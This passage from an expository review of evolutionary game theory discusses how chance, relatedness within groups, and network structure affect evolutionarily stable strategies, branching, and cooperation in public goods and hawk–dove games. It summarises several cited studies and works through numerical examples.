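Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, calculated how much luck helps the mixed ESS. If Hawks, Doves and players of the ESS each start with a third of a large population, their formula gives the ESS a 51 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 33 per cent if luck gave it no advantage. Otherwise the ESS disappears, leaving a mixture of Hawks and Doves. The ESS's chance of taking over does not approach 100 per cent as the population grows, although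 some theorists had expected it to.

Over a longer period, new mutations favour the ESS. A single player of the ESS in a population of Hawks and Doves is about 1.7 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, while a Hawk and a Dove arriving together in a population at the ESS have almost no chance of taking over. If no ESS mutant appears, the mixture of Hawks and Doves lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

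Chance can also prevent or reverse evolutionary branching. *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* (Johnson, Altrock and Kimmel, 2021) lets both the production of a public good and the size of the neighbourhood that shares it evolve. Small populations sometimes failed to branch, or branched and then lost one of the branches.

### Groups that include relatives

When relatives meet, a mutant's companions may carry the same mutation. Gylling and Brännström (2018), in *Effects of Relatedness on the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied additive public goods in an unlimited population where this happens. Let K be the number of members of a mutant's group, itself included, who share its strategy through common descent. Write m₁ for the average of K and m₂ for the average of K². A contribution is singular if

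m₁B′(nx) = C′(x),

because a mutation changes m₁ contributions on average, while each mutant pays only for its own. In the game with benefit 4√s, the singular contribution is m₁². It rises from 1 when companions are unrelated to 16 when all four are clones, which is the contribution that is best for the group.

The second-order tests change too:

| x* is | unrelated companions | related companions |
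|---|---|---|
| a local ESS | B″ < C″ | m₂B″ < C″ |
| convergence stable | nB″ < C″ | nm₁B″ < C″ |
| an NIS | (2n − 1)B″ < C″ | (2nm₁ − m₂)B″ < C″ |

Gylling and Brännström derived the conditions for a local ESS and for convergence stability. They did not examine the NIS property, but the same expansion gives its condition. In a group of clones, all three weights equal n², so the tests coincide, as they do in any optimisation model.

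With diminishing returns, relatedness makes branching less likely. In the earlier snowdrift example, the population converged to 0.6 and then split. If one meeting in twenty is instead between relatives with the same strategy and the rest are random, the singular contribution rises to about 0.65 and becomes a local ESS, so the population no longer splits. Greater variation in relatedness has a similar effect, because it raises m₂ without changing m₁.

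Gylling and Brännström also prove that relatedness raises a singular contribution that is convergence stable and lowers one that is a repeller. In the snowdrift example with a repeller at 0.6, the same relatedness (one meeting in twenty) lowers the repeller to about 0.48, so a population that starts at 0.5 evolves to full contribution instead of none.

With increasing returns, relatedness can destabilise an equilibrium. If a tenth of the duets are between relatives who practise the same amount, the equilibrium rises from 0.5 to about 1.08. Once the proportion reaches a quarter, there is no convergence stable equilibrium, and practice increases without limit.

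### Neighbours on a network

A network creates a similar effect, since offspring live next to their parents and imitators next to the players they copy. In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, every player has the same number of neighbours. Each player organises a game with its neighbours and joins the games they organise, so in groups of n members everyone plays n games. At each step a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with higher-payoff neighbours more likely to win.

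Contributions increase when (n + 2)B′(nx) is greater than nC′(x). The direction of selection is therefore the same as if m₁ were (n + 2)/n, or 1.4 in groups of five. The consequences depend on the benefit curve:

- *Linear.* Contributions evolve to the maximum if the multiplier is above n²/(n + 2), and to zero if it is below. For groups of five the critical value is about 3.6, compared with 5 when groups form at random.
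- *Saturating.* With benefit 10(1 − e^(−s)), a cost of 1 per unit and groups of five, the single ESS is a contribution of 0.53. In random groups it would be 0.46.
- *Sigmoid.* Let the benefit be 2/(1 + e^(−5(s − T))), where T is the total at which it rises most steeply. For T = 2.5 there is an ESS at 0.60 and a repeller at 0.40, compared with 0.58 and 0.42 in random groups. For T = 4.8 the upper contribution would exceed the maximum of 1, so only a repeller at 0.86 remains, and the population evolves to 0 or 1.

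The network analysis tests for convergence stability and resistance to nearby mutants, but not for the NIS property or resistance to distant mutants, and it does not cover the chance of takeover. Because the cost is linear, both tests depend only on the sign of B″. The general formula for convergence stability omits a factor of n. This makes no difference when the cost is linear, but for a non-linear cost the condition should be (n + 2)B″ < C″.

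The results also depend on how players replace one another. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, note that cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma can persist if neighbours compete for the place of a player who has died, but not if a successful player reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In the second case, successful cooperators mostly have cooperators as neighbours, so their offspring tend to replace other cooperators.

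Ispolatov and colleagues simulated groups arranged in a ring, where each group plays a continuous prisoner's dilemma against its neighbours and the members of each group play it against one another. Contributing is a disadvantage at both levels, but it can persist if neighbouring groups compete directly to survive or reproduce. They found which contributions persist but did not test whether any of them is an ESS or a CSS.

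Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, combine a finite population, a network and two kinds of mutant. They consider games with three discrete strategies, so the CSS and NIS tests for continuous strategies do not apply. To be stable, a resident strategy must earn more than both kinds of mutant, and each kind's chance of taking over must be smaller than its initial share of the population. Their examples use populations of 11 to 200 individuals, with ten mutants in each.

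Having few neighbours can create or destroy stability. In a coordination game, where every strategy is an ESS in an unlimited population, only the one that earns most against itself remains stable. In a version of rock–paper–scissors, paper becomes stable if it earns more against itself than the other strategies do against themselves. Dubey and Chakraborty also add a third strategy to hawk–dove, *Bourgeois*, which plays Hawk when it owns the prize and Dove when it does not. Bourgeois is an ESS in an unlimited population if the harm from fighting exceeds the value of the prize, but on a network it is stable only if individuals have enough neighbours.
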